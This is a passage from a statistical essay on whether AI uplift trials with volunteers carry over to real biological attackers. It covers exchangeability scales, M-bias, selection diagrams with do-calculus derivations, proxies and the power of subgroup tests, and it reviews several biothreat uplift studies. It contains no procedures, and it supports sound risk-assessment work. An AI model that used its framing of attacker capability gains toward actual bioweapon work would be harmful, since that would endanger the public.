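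Epidemiologists often expect ratios to be more stable than differences, but Dahabreh, Robertson and Steingrimsson see no logical reason for this to be true in general. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, suggest choosing a scale according to whom the treatment could affect. A drug that prevents strokes can help only people who would otherwise have one, so a natural measure of its effect is the fraction of strokes it prevents. AI assistance can add successes only among people who would otherwise fail, which favours the failure ratio, the scale that gives the largest effect in the table. This argument assumes that AI never causes anyone to fail who would have succeeded without it, which is doubtful given how often the models in the Active Site trial gave wrong advice.

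The choice also depends on why attackers have a lower baseline. If half of them cannot get the necessary equipment, with or without AI, their success rates with and without AI are both half those of volunteers, and the ratio version holds. If instead a tenth of trained volunteers succeed with or without AI because of some advantage that attackers lack, both rates are ten points lower for trained attackers than for trained volunteers. AI then raises trained attackers' success rate from 10% to 25%, and the difference version holds. An assessor who can say what holds attackers back therefore has some basis for choosing a scale.

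Under the difference version, the average effect among attackers can be calculated from the trial and the attackers' mix of characteristics alone. The ratio version also requires the attackers' baseline, as does combining the groups' ratios into an overall ratio. In the original example, with matching baselines, the overall ratio among attackers is $24.2/14 \approx 1.73$. Weighting the two groups' ratios by their shares of attackers gives 1.69, which is slightly too low. The correct weights are each group's share of the successes that would occur without AI, about 14% for the untrained and 86% for the trained.

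### Why the trial cannot test the assumption

Every version of exchangeability over participation compares volunteers with attackers, so the trial cannot test it without data on attackers. If trained volunteers gain 15 points, the trial's results would be the same whether trained attackers gain 2, 15 or 40 points. Comparing the two arms more carefully does not help, because both consist of volunteers.

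Medical researchers can sometimes check part of the assumption against outcomes in the target population. Robertson, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Transportability methods for failure-time outcomes under assumptions for relative effect measures*, used a trial of lung cancer screening with 51,274 participants to predict deaths in a representative sample of eligible Americans. They adjusted for thirteen characteristics, including age, education, smoking history and several diseases. Under the whole-distribution version, they predicted that 8.7% of people who did not receive the new type of scan would die within six years, but 15.0% died in the national sample. The unadjusted rate in the trial was 6.8%, so the adjustment closed less than a quarter of the gap.

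Robertson and colleagues estimated that the ratio of death rates with and without the new scan was 0.92 under both versions of the exchangeability assumption, but the estimated reduction in the death rate was 0.62 percentage points under the whole-distribution version and 1.23 under the ratio version. They consider the ratio version more plausible. However, its baseline death rate matched the national figure only because the method takes the baseline from the national data. Nobody in the national sample had received the new scan, so the study could not check whether the ratio applied to that population.

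There is no comparable record of how often attackers with known levels of training succeed at a defined task without AI. Such a record would let an assessor test only the half of the mean version that concerns $Y^0$. An assessor who found identical baselines for attackers and volunteers would still not know whether the two groups gain equally from AI.

Running several trials with different kinds of volunteers provides another partial check. If the difference version holds between attackers and every trial's volunteers, then volunteers with the same $X$ must gain equally in all the trials. Dahabreh, Petito and colleagues point out that unequal gains would show that the assumptions fail for at least one trial, but equal gains would not prove them true. For example, if trained students gained 15 points from AI and trained military personnel gained 4 on the same task, accounting for training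 would not be enough to make both groups exchangeable with attackers. Gains of 15 points in both groups would be more reassuring, but both would still consist of people who agreed to take part in a study.

### Why matching on more characteristics may not help

Matching volunteers and attackers on as many characteristics as possible often makes the assumption more credible, but it can also make the two groups less comparable, as another invented example shows.

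Suppose half of volunteers and half of attackers are skilled at judging AI output. AI adds 20 percentage points to a skilled person's chance of success and nothing to anyone else's, so the average effect is 10 points in both populations and the trial result is correct for attackers without adjustment. Suppose also that 80% of volunteers but only 20% of attackers are enthusiastic about AI, that enthusiasm is unrelated to skill, and that people use AI heavily if they are enthusiastic, skilled or both.

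The trial records heavy use but not skill or enthusiasm. Among heavy users, 56% of volunteers are skilled, compared with 83% of attackers, because volunteers are more likely to be heavy users out of enthusiasm alone. Matching on heavy use therefore compares groups with different proportions of skilled people. Heavy users in the trial gain about 11.1 points and light users gain nothing. Since 60% of attackers are heavy users, the weighted average gives an estimated effect on attackers of $0.6 \times 11.1 \approx 6.7$ points, but the true effect is 10.

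Statisticians call this *M-bias*, after the shape of the causal graph that produces it. It arises when researchers adjust for a characteristic that has two separate causes, one related to who takes part and the other to the outcome. In *To Adjust or Not to Adjust?*, Ding and Miratrix (2014) studied the equivalent problem in comparisons of treated and untreated people. They found that M-bias tends to be small compared with the bias from failing to adjust for a real difference, and that adjusting is generally the better choice. The example shows that matching can do harm, but it is not a reason to avoid matching in general.

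A similar problem can arise if an assessor restricts the target population ($R=0$) to attackers who already use AI because they seem most relevant. *Selection on treatment in the target population* (2022) shows that selecting people by the treatment they use can destroy exchangeability with trial participants. Trained attackers who choose to use AI may be the ones who expect to benefit from it most. Trained volunteers got access at random, so they would not represent this group even if they represented trained attackers as a whole.

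Adjusting for some characteristics adds error without reducing bias. Mehrotra and colleagues simulated studies in which the true effect was 70 in the trial and 40 in the target population. Every adjustment that included the necessary effect modifier was correct on average. Among these, the least accurate also included a characteristic that differed between the populations but had no influence on the outcome, while the most accurate included all the causes of the outcome. Volunteers and attackers may differ in age, politics or criminal history, but adjusting for these differences is worthwhile only if they affect success at the task or how much AI helps. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological AI evaluations, includes practitioners' suggestion to record participants' education, technical background, AI experience and cognitive or behavioural features, which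 are more plausible causes of success.

Each added characteristic also divides the volunteers into smaller groups. Ten yes-or-no characteristics define 1,024 possible combinations, and Active Site's trial had 153 participants. Most combinations would contain nobody, so researchers would have to use a statistical model to estimate the AI's effect for those combinations.

### A target population that nobody has sampled

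The weights $P(X=x \mid R=0)$ are easiest to obtain when researchers have a list of the target population. *Extending inferences from randomized participants to all eligible individuals* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2017) uses the Coronary Artery Surgery Study, which compared heart surgery plus medication with medication alone. Doctors identified 2,099 eligible patients, of whom 780 agreed to be randomized and 1,319 declined. The study recorded the same baseline characteristics for both groups, so researchers could see how participants differed from those who declined.

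Extending a result in this way is usually called *generalising*, because the trial's own eligibility rules define the target population. Dahabreh and colleagues reserve *transporting* for targets that include people the trial would not have admitted. In the heart study, surgery reduced ten-year mortality by 3.0 percentage points among participants, and Dahabreh and colleagues estimated a reduction of 1.3 to 1.9 points among those who declined. All of these estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect. The adjustment was small partly because the two groups had similar characteristics.

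Researchers without such a list can combine a trial with a separate sample from the target population, as the lung screening study did. Dahabreh, Haneuse and colleagues (2019) show in *Study designs for extending causal inferences from a randomized trial* that this can work even if nobody knows what fraction of the target population was sampled. The sample must be random, or at least resemble a random sample, an assumption they say researchers often leave unstated.

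Researchers have neither a list nor a random sample of attackers. Police and court records describe people who were caught, who may be less skilled or less careful than those who were not. Intelligence agencies may know about others, but only those who attracted their attention. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to define their target population carefully, for example by specifying whether it consists of novices or experts. An assessor can define a population of attackers this way without being able to count how many attackers are novices or experts.

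The attackers' mix of characteristics is therefore an assumption, and the answer changes with it. In the original example, if a share $p$ of attackers are untrained, the average effect among attackers is

$$3p + 15(1-p) = 15 - 12p \text{ points}.$$

An assessor who thinks that between 20% and 70% of attackers are untrained would estimate an effect between 6.6 points (at 70%) and 12.6 points (at 20%). One who knew nothing about their training could only place the effect between 3 and 15 points, and even that range depends on the difference version holding within each group. With more characteristics, the assessor also has to specify how they occur together. If 60% of attackers are trained and half use AI heavily, the share who are both trained and heavy users could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

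## Selection diagrams and transport formulas

It is hard to judge directly whether volunteers and attackers with the same $X$ would have the same average outcomes. Causal graphs let an assessor start from smaller, easier judgements, such as whether attackers work in worse laboratories or whether determined people spend longer on a task, and work out whether together they support transport.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, extended causal graphs to compare two populations. They complained that research on generalising from experiments mostly described "threats", meaning what might go wrong, and rarely gave "licensing assumptions", meaning conditions under which a result would carry over. Guidance on uplift trials still focuses more on threats. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns about convenience samples, short artificial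 tasks and fast-changing AI systems. These warnings are sensible, but an assessor concerned with attackers also needs to know the conditions under which a result from volunteers would apply to attackers.

### A causal graph for an uplift trial

In a causal graph, nodes stand for variables and arrows stand for possible direct effects. An assessor might draw this one for an uplift trial.

| Node | Arrows to | Reason |
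|---|---|---|
| Skill | AI access, AI use, success | Skilled people may seek out AI, ask it better questions and do better work anyway |
| Determination | AI access, AI use, hours worked, success | Determined people may seek out AI, keep questioning it, work longer and take more care |
| AI access | AI use | People need access before they can use AI |
| AI use | Hours worked, success | Advice can save time, encourage people to carry on and improve their work |
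| Hours worked | Success | More time allows more attempts |
| Setting | Hours worked, success | A laboratory has opening times and equipment |

The arrows into AI access describe life outside the trial, where people choose whether to get AI. Access and use are separate nodes because people with access may use AI little or badly. In the AI arm of the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues recorded total usage from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that models process). Zhang found that models alone often scored higher than novices working with them.

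Leaving out an arrow is a stronger assumption than drawing one, because a missing arrow rules out a direct effect, while an arrow allows for an effect of any size in either direction, or none. This graph has no arrow directly from AI access to success, which means assuming that access makes no difference to people who never use it. It also has no arrow from determination to skill, and that assumption is more doubtful.

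A *path* is any chain of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. If every path between two variables is blocked, the variables are statistically unrelated. Conditioning on a variable means comparing only people who have the same value of it. This blocks any path that leaves the variable along an arrow. For example, conditioning on AI use blocks the path from AI access through AI use to success.

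The opposite happens at a *collider*, a variable that two arrows on a path both point into. A collider blocks the path until someone conditions on it or on something it affects. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of two coin tosses, which are independent until someone reports that at least one coin came up tails. In the graph above, AI use is a collider between skill and determination, as heavy use was between skill and enthusiasm in the M-bias example.

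The notation $do(a)$ stands for an intervention that sets everyone's AI access to the value $a$, whatever they would have chosen. On the graph, the intervention deletes every arrow into AI access, as random assignment does in practice. $P(y \mid do(a))$ is the probability of outcome $y$ after the intervention. When the outcome is binary, with 1 for success and 0 for failure, $P(Y=1 \mid do(a))$ equals $E[Y^a]$.

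### Selection nodes

Pearl and Bareinboim add square *selection nodes*, labelled $S$, to represent differences between populations. A selection node points at a variable if the mechanism behind that variable might differ between volunteers and attackers. The variable might respond differently to its causes, or causes missing from the graph might be more common in one population. The graph with its selection nodes is a *selection diagram*. Changing $S$ from the volunteers' value to the attackers' value, $s^*$, switches from one population to the other. With an asterisk marking attackers' probabilities,

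$$P^*(y \mid do(a)) = P(y \mid do(a), s^*).$$

The assessor makes the substantive assumptions by leaving out selection nodes, because each omission assumes that a mechanism is the same in both populations. For example, if no selection node points at success, the assessor is assuming that an attacker and a volunteer with the same skill, determination, AI use, hours and setting have the same chance of succeeding.

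An assessor can omit a selection node only with a reason to believe that the populations do not differ at that variable. A mere suspicion of a difference, or ignorance about attackers, is therefore enough to include the node from the start. If every variable has one, the assessor can assume no shared mechanism, and the trial is of no help. Bareinboim and Pearl (2016), in *Causal inference and the data-fusion problem*, likewise point out that an analyst who does not know what two populations have in common cannot justify any transport between them.

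A set of variables $T$ is *S-admissible* if conditioning on it blocks every path from the selection nodes to success, once the intervention has deleted the arrows into AI access. In symbols,

$$(Y \perp S \mid T, A) \text{ in } D_{\overline{A}},$$

where $\perp$ means "is independent of", $D$ is the selection diagram and the bar over $A$ marks the deletion. Pearl and Bareinboim show that if a set of measured characteristics is S-admissible, and people have those characteristics before they get access, then reweighting the trial result by those characteristics gives the effect in the target population.

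### A difference in a measured trait

Suppose the only selection node points at skill, which the trial measured as $X$. Every path from that node to success goes through skill and leaves it along an outgoing arrow, so conditioning on skill blocks them all, which means skill is S-admissible.

The proof of the reweighting formula uses the *do-calculus*, three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions, which Pearl (2012), in *The Do-Calculus Revisited*, sets out in compact form. Rule 1 allows an analyst to drop an observation that carries no further information about the outcome. Applied to a selection node, it states that

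$$P(y \mid do(a), x, s^*) = P(y \mid do(a), x) \quad \text{if } (Y \perp S \mid X, A) \text{ in } D_{\overline{A}}.$$

The condition on the right is S-admissibility. The derivation then runs as follows:

$$\begin{aligned}
P^*(y \mid do(a)) &= P(y \mid do(a), s^*) \\
&= \sum_x P(y \mid do(a), x, s^*)\,P(x \mid do(a), s^*) \\
&= \sum_x P(y \mid do(a), x)\,P(x \mid do(a), s^*) \\
&= \sum_x P(y \mid do(a), x)\,P(x \mid s^*) \\
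&= \sum_x P(y \mid do(a), x)\,P^*(x).
\end{aligned}$$

The second line splits the population by skill, and the third applies Rule 1. The fourth uses Rule 3 to drop $do(a)$ from the weights, because getting access cannot change the skill people already had. The last line only changes the notation.

This is the same weighted average that conditional exchangeability produced, but it now follows from assumptions about the diagram's arrows. Bareinboim and Pearl describe S-admissibility as the graphical counterpart of exchangeability. The only fact about attackers that an assessor needs for this formula is their distribution of skill, because the diagram already assumes that they are as determined as volunteers.

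The diagram has no arrow from determination to skill, and this doubtful assumption now matters. If determined people acquire more skill, then skill is a collider on the path $S \to$ skill $\leftarrow$ determination $\to$ success, and conditioning on skill opens that path. Bareinboim and Pearl use a diagram with this structure, in which an unmeasured variable affects both the trait and the outcome, as an example where transport is impossible.

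For example, suppose that 20% of each population is determined, and that determined people always train until they are skilled. Half of the other volunteers learned the same skill in university courses, but none of the other attackers did. Then 60% of volunteers are skilled, and only a third of those are determined, while all skilled attackers are determined. If AI adds 30 points for determined people and nothing for anyone else, skilled volunteers gain 10 points on average and skilled attackers gain 30. Reweighting by skill gives an average effect among attackers of $0.2 \times 10 = 2$ points, but the true average is $0.2 \times 30 = 6$.

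### A difference in AI access or AI use

Attackers may be more or less likely than volunteers to have AI already. This difference puts a selection node on AI access, but an assessor can ignore the node. Intervening on access deletes every arrow into access, including the one from the selection node, so the difference cannot affect success. Pearl and Bareinboim explain that randomisation removes differences in people's tendency to take a treatment. The share of attackers who already have AI still matters for estimating how much harm AI is causing now, but not for estimating the effect of access on an attacker.

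A selection node on AI *use* remains relevant after the intervention on access. Given the same access, attackers might question a model more persistently than volunteers, or more cautiously because they fear exposure. The intervention leaves the arrows into AI use in place, so the path from the selection node through AI use to success stays open. Conditioning on AI use closes that path but opens others, because AI use is a collider between the selection node and both skill and determination. An assessor would have to condition on AI use, skill and determination.

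The Active Site data do not show that this is unnecessary. Hong and colleagues found no clear relation between how heavily participants used AI and whether they succeeded at cell culture (odds ratio 1.39, 95% interval 0.71 to 2.73), but the interval is wide enough to include a large benefit. Participants also chose how much to use AI, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit from heavy use.

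Researchers could randomise use as well as access, for instance by requiring some participants to consult a model at every step. That would delete the arrows into AI use, including the one from the selection node. The trial would then measure the effect of heavy use. To predict the effect of releasing a model, an assessor would still need to know how heavily attackers would use it.

### A difference in success itself

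Attackers might have a different chance of success from volunteers even with the same skill, determination, AI use, hours and setting. The selection node then points directly at success. Conditioning on other variables cannot block a direct arrow, so no set of variables is S-admissible, and the trial alone cannot identify the effect among attackers.

Records of actual attackers would help only if nothing affected both their access to AI and their success. An assessor could then compare attackers who had AI with attackers who did not, and would not need the trial. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, proved that otherwise even perfect records are not enough, by constructing two models that produce the same available data but different effects.

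Their construction is artificial, but it translates easily. Half of all people have some hidden trait, and outside trials the people with the trait are exactly the ones who get AI. In the trial, volunteers succeed if they have either AI or the trait, but not both. Two hypotheses about attackers are possible:

- Attackers succeed if they have both AI and the trait, or neither.
- Attackers always succeed.

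In the records, every attacker has both or neither, so every attacker succeeds under either hypothesis. If all attackers had AI, however, the success rate would be 50% under one hypothesis and 100% under the other. Even with unlimited trial data and attacker records, an assessor could not tell which hypothesis is right.

A difference in setting can also prevent transport. Conditioning on setting blocks the path from the selection node to success, so the graph allows the trial's results to be reweighted by setting. But a trial usually puts all its volunteers in one setting, such as an equipped laboratory, so it has nobody in the attackers' settings to reweight. This is a failure of positivity, which depends on who was in the trial and is not shown on the graph.

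### Proxies

Researchers often record something convenient in place of the characteristic that matters. Suppose that bench skill, meaning practical ability in a laboratory, determines how much AI helps, but the trial records only whether volunteers have a biology degree. AI adds 20 points for people with bench skill and 2 points for everyone else. Among degree holders, 50% of volunteers but only 10% of attackers have bench skill. The effect among degree holders is then

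$$\begin{aligned}
\text{volunteers: } & 0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 2 = 11 \text{ points}, \\
\text{attackers: } & 0.1 \times 20 + 0.9 \times 2 = 3.8 \text{ points}.
\end{aligned}$$

Matching on degrees pairs people with the same degree but different abilities, and it overstates the effect among attackers with degrees almost threefold.

Pearl and Bareinboim's example concerns a treatment whose effect depends on age, in a trial that recorded only language skills, a proxy for age. New Yorkers might be much older or younger than people in Los Angeles with the same language skills, and so respond differently. They also show that the right adjustment depends on why the proxy differs between the populations, which cannot be determined from data on the proxy.

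The degree example can be extended to show this. Let half of volunteers hold degrees, and let 10% of the volunteers without degrees have bench skill. The average effect among volunteers is $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times 3.8 = 7.4$ points. If 38% of attackers hold degrees, reweighting by degree gives $0.38 \times 11 + 0.62 \times 3.8 \approx 6.5$ points. The true effect among attackers could be either of the following:

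- **7.4 points**, if attackers have as much bench skill as volunteers (30% in each population) but mostly learned it outside university. The selection node points at the degree, which has no effect on success. The unadjusted trial result is correct, and reweighting spoils it.
- **2.8 points**, if only about 4.5% of attackers have bench skill, and skilled and unskilled attackers are each as likely to hold a degree as their counterparts among the volunteers. The selection node points at bench skill. Both the unadjusted result and the reweighted one are more than twice as high as the truth.

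In both cases 38% of attackers hold degrees, and 10% of those who do have bench skill.

In *Extrapolation of causal effects*, Khosrowi (2019) doubts that proxies can stand in for unmeasured traits in many extrapolations, because using a proxy requires knowing how it relates to the underlying trait in both populations. Some traits, especially psychological ones, may have no outward sign until people respond to the intervention, and determination could well be one of them.

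### Variables that AI changes

AI access can change how many hours a person works, though not the skill they had beforehand. Someone who gets useful advice may carry on for weeks after they would otherwise have given up. The Active Site trial limited differences in hours by fixing the schedule and forbidding study outside it, whereas attackers set their own hours.

Take a simpler graph in which AI access affects both hours and success, hours affect success, and nothing else affects both. If the only selection node points at hours, written $Z$, then hours are S-admissible and

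$$P^*(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(a), z)\,P^*(z \mid do(a)).$$

The derivation is the same as for skill until the step that drops $do(a)$ from the weights. That step is invalid here because AI access changes the hours people work. Estimating the effect for attackers therefore requires one set of weights with AI and another without, as in this invented example.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
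| Success rate of people who work long hours | 20% | 30% |
| Success rate of people who work short hours | 5% | 10% |
| Share of volunteers who work long hours | 40% | 50% |
| Share of attackers who work long hours | 60% | 90% |
| Overall success rate of volunteers | 11% | 20% |
| Overall success rate of attackers | 14% | 28% |

AI adds 9 points for volunteers and 14 for attackers. An assessor who treated hours like skill and used the 60% figure for both arms would get $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 5 = 8$ points. That calculation leaves out the attackers who work long hours only because they have AI.

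The formula fails if determination affects both hours and success, as it does in the original graph. Hours are then a collider on the path $S \to$ hours $\leftarrow$ determination $\to$ success, and conditioning on hours opens that path. Active Site paid participants by the hour, which gave even half-hearted ones a reason to turn up, and volunteers attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average. An attacker who works as many hours without pay is probably more determined, and may therefore succeed more often. The success rates in the first two rows of the table would then differ between volunteers and attackers. AI use causes the same problem in the original graph, though trials can log AI use.

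Conditioning on determination would fix this, if anyone could measure it in both populations. Another approach is to try to make volunteers as determined as attackers. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* suggests that payment could imitate a malicious actor's motivation. Paying volunteers for this reason is an attempt to remove the selection node on determination.

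Even without this problem, an analyst could not estimate the weights $P^*(z \mid do(a))$, which describe how long attackers would work if all of them had AI and how long if none did. Pearl and Bareinboim discuss a medical version in which a drug changes a biomarker, such as cholesterol, that in turn affects disease. An analyst can estimate the weights in that case by observing the biomarker in patients who happen to take the drug, provided nothing else affects both the drug-taking and the biomarker. But determined attackers may be more likely both to get AI and to work long hours, so even a complete record of attackers' hours could give the wrong weights. In medicine, a second randomised trial in the target population would solve this, but nobody can run one on attackers.

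A longer formula asks less of the attackers. Suppose AI changes hours only by improving a person's plan, $W$, and attackers differ from volunteers only in how long they persist with a plan of a given quality. If AI access also has no effect on success except through the plan and the hours that follow from it, then

$$P^*(y \mid do(a)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(a), z) \sum_w P(w \mid do(a))\,P^*(z \mid w).$$

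The trial supplies everything except $P^*(z \mid w)$, which describes how long attackers persist with good and bad plans. Histories of past attacks could in principle help estimate it, even if the attackers had no AI. But determined people may both plan better and persist longer, in which case this formula fails as well.

### Completeness

In 2013, Bareinboim and Pearl published an algorithm that determines whether a transport formula exists for any selection diagram. It groups variables connected by unmeasured common causes and breaks the target effect into one factor for each group. It takes each factor from the trial if possible. Where a selection node prevents this, it tries to calculate the factor from observational data on the target population. If neither works, no transport formula exists, and the algorithm returns the part of the graph responsible, called an *s-hedge*. The simplest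 s-hedge is the case above in which a selection node points at success and a hidden trait affects both access and success.

They proved that any formula the algorithm returns is correct, and that if it stops without returning one, none exists for that diagram. They also proved that the rules of the do-calculus, with ordinary probability, are enough to derive every formula that exists. So when the algorithm finds no formula, neither a larger trial nor a different derivation can produce one under the diagram's assumptions.

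These results assume that the analyst has observational data on the target population, which assessors mostly lack for attackers. A finding that an effect cannot be transported still holds without those data, because having less data cannot make the effect identifiable. But a valid transport formula is of little use without the attacker data it requires.

"No formula exists" also means that none exists without assumptions beyond those in the graph. Pearl and Bareinboim call their analysis worst-case because it allows any variable to modify any effect, and they note that further assumptions can permit transport where the graph alone does not. The ratio version of exchangeability is one such assumption, since an ordinary causal graph cannot express that ratios stay constant. In the earlier case where half of attackers cannot get equipment, a graph with no node for equipment needs a selection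 node on success, but the ratio assumption and the attackers' baseline still give the effect. An effect that cannot be identified exactly can also sometimes be bounded. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) derives upper and lower bounds for outcomes in a target population when exact transport fails.

### Can anyone draw the graph?

Transport formulas depend on having a selection diagram. According to *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026), the standard theory assumes that both populations have the same variables and the same arrows, and that the analyst knows which mechanisms differ. One can fairly object that nobody knows which mechanisms differ for attackers.

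Khosrowi develops the objection by distinguishing three ways populations can differ: in how common a characteristic is, in how strongly it changes an effect, and in which causes operate. Reweighting corrects only for the first. In one of his examples, extra teaching makes schooling more effective in one place, but in another it lowers students' confidence because their classmates look down on them for needing it. Adjusting for how many students get extra teaching would then push the estimate in the wrong direction.

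Ruling out such differences leads to what philosophers call the *extrapolator's circle*. To confirm that skill changes the effect of AI in the same way among attackers as among volunteers, an assessor would have to observe skilled and unskilled attackers with and without AI. An assessor who had made those observations would already know the effect among attackers and would not need the trial.

The philosopher Daniel Steel proposed solving this problem by comparing mechanisms only at late stages through which any effect must pass. His main example is aflatoxin, a mould toxin that causes cancer in some animals and was a suspected cause of liver cancer in exposed people. Khosrowi accepts that this approach is promising for explaining effects that have already appeared in the target population. He argues that it helps much less with predicting the effect of something that has not happened yet,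 at least with the quantitative data economists prefer, and he suggests turning to qualitative evidence. Assessments of unreleased models are also predictions about something that has not happened yet.

The statistician Andrew Gelman wrote in *Long discussion about causal inference and the use of hierarchical models* (2012) that he finds it easier to think about transport problems with multilevel models, which estimate how much effects vary between groups. Bareinboim replied that anyone who accepts the assumptions encoded in a causal model must also accept the conclusions that follow from them.

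Pearl and Bareinboim concede that a selection diagram requires more knowledge than an ordinary causal graph, and that analysts may have only part of it. They argue that every transported result relies on such knowledge, and that a diagram lets critics see it. Explicit assumptions attract criticism, so researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". An assessor who applies a volunteer result to attackers without adjustment also implicitly assumes a diagram, usually one with no selection node that could affect success, and few would defend that diagram openly.

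Stating an assumption openly does not make it true, so this reply does not resolve the extrapolator's circle. But the circle is mainly a problem for showing that a result *does* transport. Adding arrows or selection nodes to a diagram only weakens its assumptions, so it can never make an impossible transport possible. If an assessor cannot rule out that attackers differ from volunteers in determination, and that determination is unmeasured and affects both access to AI and success, then the graph alone does not justify transporting the result, whatever the rest of the diagram looks like.

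## Characteristics that trials have measured

To reweight a trial result, an assessor needs measured characteristics, $X$, that account for the relevant differences between volunteers and attackers. Uplift researchers have mostly recorded education, subject knowledge, reasoning ability and experience with AI. All of these could plausibly change how much AI helps. For example, someone who knows more biology might need less help or might make better use of it. The trials so far give only weak evidence about which is true.

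### Subgroup tests in the Active Site trial

Hong and colleagues asked their volunteers about their education, field of study and previous use of AI, and scored their hands-on biology experience on a 30-point scale. At the end of the trial, 127 of the 153 volunteers took a test of nonverbal reasoning. The researchers checked whether biology experience, AI experience or reasoning changed the effect of AI on success at cell culture. They left the later tasks out of this analysis because too few people had completed them.

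For each characteristic, they compared a statistical model in which the AI's odds ratio was the same for everyone with one in which it could vary. The variation appears as a *ratio of odds ratios*, the factor by which the AI's odds ratio changes when the characteristic rises by one standard deviation. A value of 1 means the odds ratio does not change.

| Characteristic | P value | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) | Gain from AI, low scorers | Gain from AI, high scorers |
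|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonverbal reasoning | 0.90 | 0.94 (0.39 to 2.27) | 16 points | 10 points |
| Prior biology experience | 0.27 | 0.68 (0.34 to 1.36) | 22 points | 4 points |
| Prior AI experience | 0.12 | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.16) | 26 points | 1 point |

The last two columns give a rough conversion into percentage points for people one standard deviation below and above the average. The conversion combines each arm's published estimates with its overall success rate, which we assume is the rate for an average person.

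None of the P values is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and Hong and colleagues conclude that they identified no subgroup with a substantially different effect. That describes the tests fairly, but it doesn't show that AI helped everyone equally. Taken at face value, the estimates for AI experience show that volunteers who had used AI little gained 26 points, while those who had used it a lot gained almost nothing. The interval also includes a much larger difference and a slight one in the opposite direction.

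The reasoning result also depends on the scale. The odds ratios for low and high scorers are nearly equal (their ratio is 0.94), but low scorers gained 16 percentage points and high scorers gained 10. Low scorers had more room to improve because they succeeded less often without AI.

Each standard deviation of higher reasoning score roughly doubled the odds of succeeding at cell culture, with or without AI. The volunteers averaged about 115 on a test where the general population averages 100. If attackers scored 100 on average but were otherwise like the volunteers, about 36% would succeed without AI, compared with 55% of the volunteers. Because these baselines differ, an assessor would get a different answer depending on whether they carried over the AI effect as a difference, a ratio or an odds ratio, and would have to choose one.

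### Why the tests could miss large differences

A trial measures differences between subgroups much less precisely than it measures the overall effect. In the cell culture task, the standard error of the overall effect was

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{0.688 \times 0.312}{77} + \frac{0.553 \times 0.447}{76}} \approx 7.8 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Now divide the volunteers into two groups, with a share $q$ in one and $1-q$ in the other. Each group's effect has a larger standard error than the whole trial's, because it comes from fewer people. If success rates are similar in the two groups, these standard errors are $s/\sqrt{q}$ and $s/\sqrt{1-q}$. The standard error of the difference between the two effects is therefore

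$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{q} + \frac{s^2}{1-q}} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}.$$

This is $2s$, or about 16 points, if the two groups are the same size, and about 26 points if one group contains a tenth of the volunteers.

If the volunteers were split into equal halves, the estimated effects in the two halves would have to differ by about 30 points to produce a P value below 0.05. If AI really added 6 points for one half and 21 for the other, a trial of this size would have only about a 16% chance of detecting the difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 1,300 people. Yet the 15-point difference is larger than the effect that Hong and colleagues estimated for the whole trial, and it would matter a great deal if most attackers resembled the second half.

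Hong and colleagues used each volunteer's exact score instead of splitting the group into halves, which gives somewhat more information. The intervals in the table already reflect this and are still wide.

A larger trial with the same entry rules would still not cover experienced attackers. Volunteers averaged under 5 out of 30 for biology experience, with a standard deviation of about 4.7, so a score of 25 would be more than four standard deviations above the mean.

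Volunteers filled in the baseline surveys at the fifth session, after those in the AI arm had been using the models for several days. A few frustrating or impressive days could have changed how they described their earlier experience. All volunteers had also received four hours of training in AI use before the trial, which may have narrowed the differences between them.

### Evidence on expertise

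The best way to learn whether experts gain more than novices is to give both groups the same task and model. OpenAI did this in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), with 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students. It randomly assigned people in each group to answer questions about biological threats using either the internet alone or the internet plus GPT-4. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and completeness by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students.

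OpenAI did not consider any of these gains statistically significant. The evidence that experts gained *more* is even weaker, because the gap between the two accuracy gains is only 0.63 points, smaller than the experts' gain, and its standard error is about 1.4 times that of the experts' gain if scores varied equally in both groups. GPT-4 is also several generations old. The study is now more useful as a model of how to design a comparison than as evidence about current AI.

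The data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio ran the novice study that Zhang reported in February 2026. It included experts, working without AI, only as a benchmark. The average scores on a test of practical virology knowledge were as follows.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Experts | 22.2% | Not measured |

Novices with AI outscored experts without it, but the effect of AI on experts is unknown because there are no scores for experts with AI. If AI brings everyone to the same level, experts would also score 27.7%, a gain of 5.5 points. If they gain as many points as novices did, they would score 44.8%. They could not improve by the same ratio as novices, because multiplying their score by 5.4 gives more than 100%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have lowered their scores.

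The study also does not show which novices gained most. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy did the written and multiple-choice tasks, while 47 with scientific or technical backgrounds did the coding tasks, so any difference between the groups could come from the tasks. Assessors also need to take care when transferring the headline figure of 4.16 to another population, because it is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a ratio of about 3.4.

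More recent evidence on experts comes from a trial in Anthropic's 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview, in which biologists with doctoral-level training wrote virology protocols. According to *Claude Mythos Preview*, a wiki entry on the model, participants who used it made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 11.6 for a control group with only the internet. *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the card's risk evaluations, adds that nobody produced a complete protocol. The model seems to have considerably helped experts write protocols, but the trial had no novices, so it cannot show whether expertise increased the benefit.

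### Why comparing separate trials does not isolate expertise

The Anthropic and Active Site trials differed in much more than participants' expertise, so comparing their results does not show that AI helps experts more than novices.

| Study | Participants | Task | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
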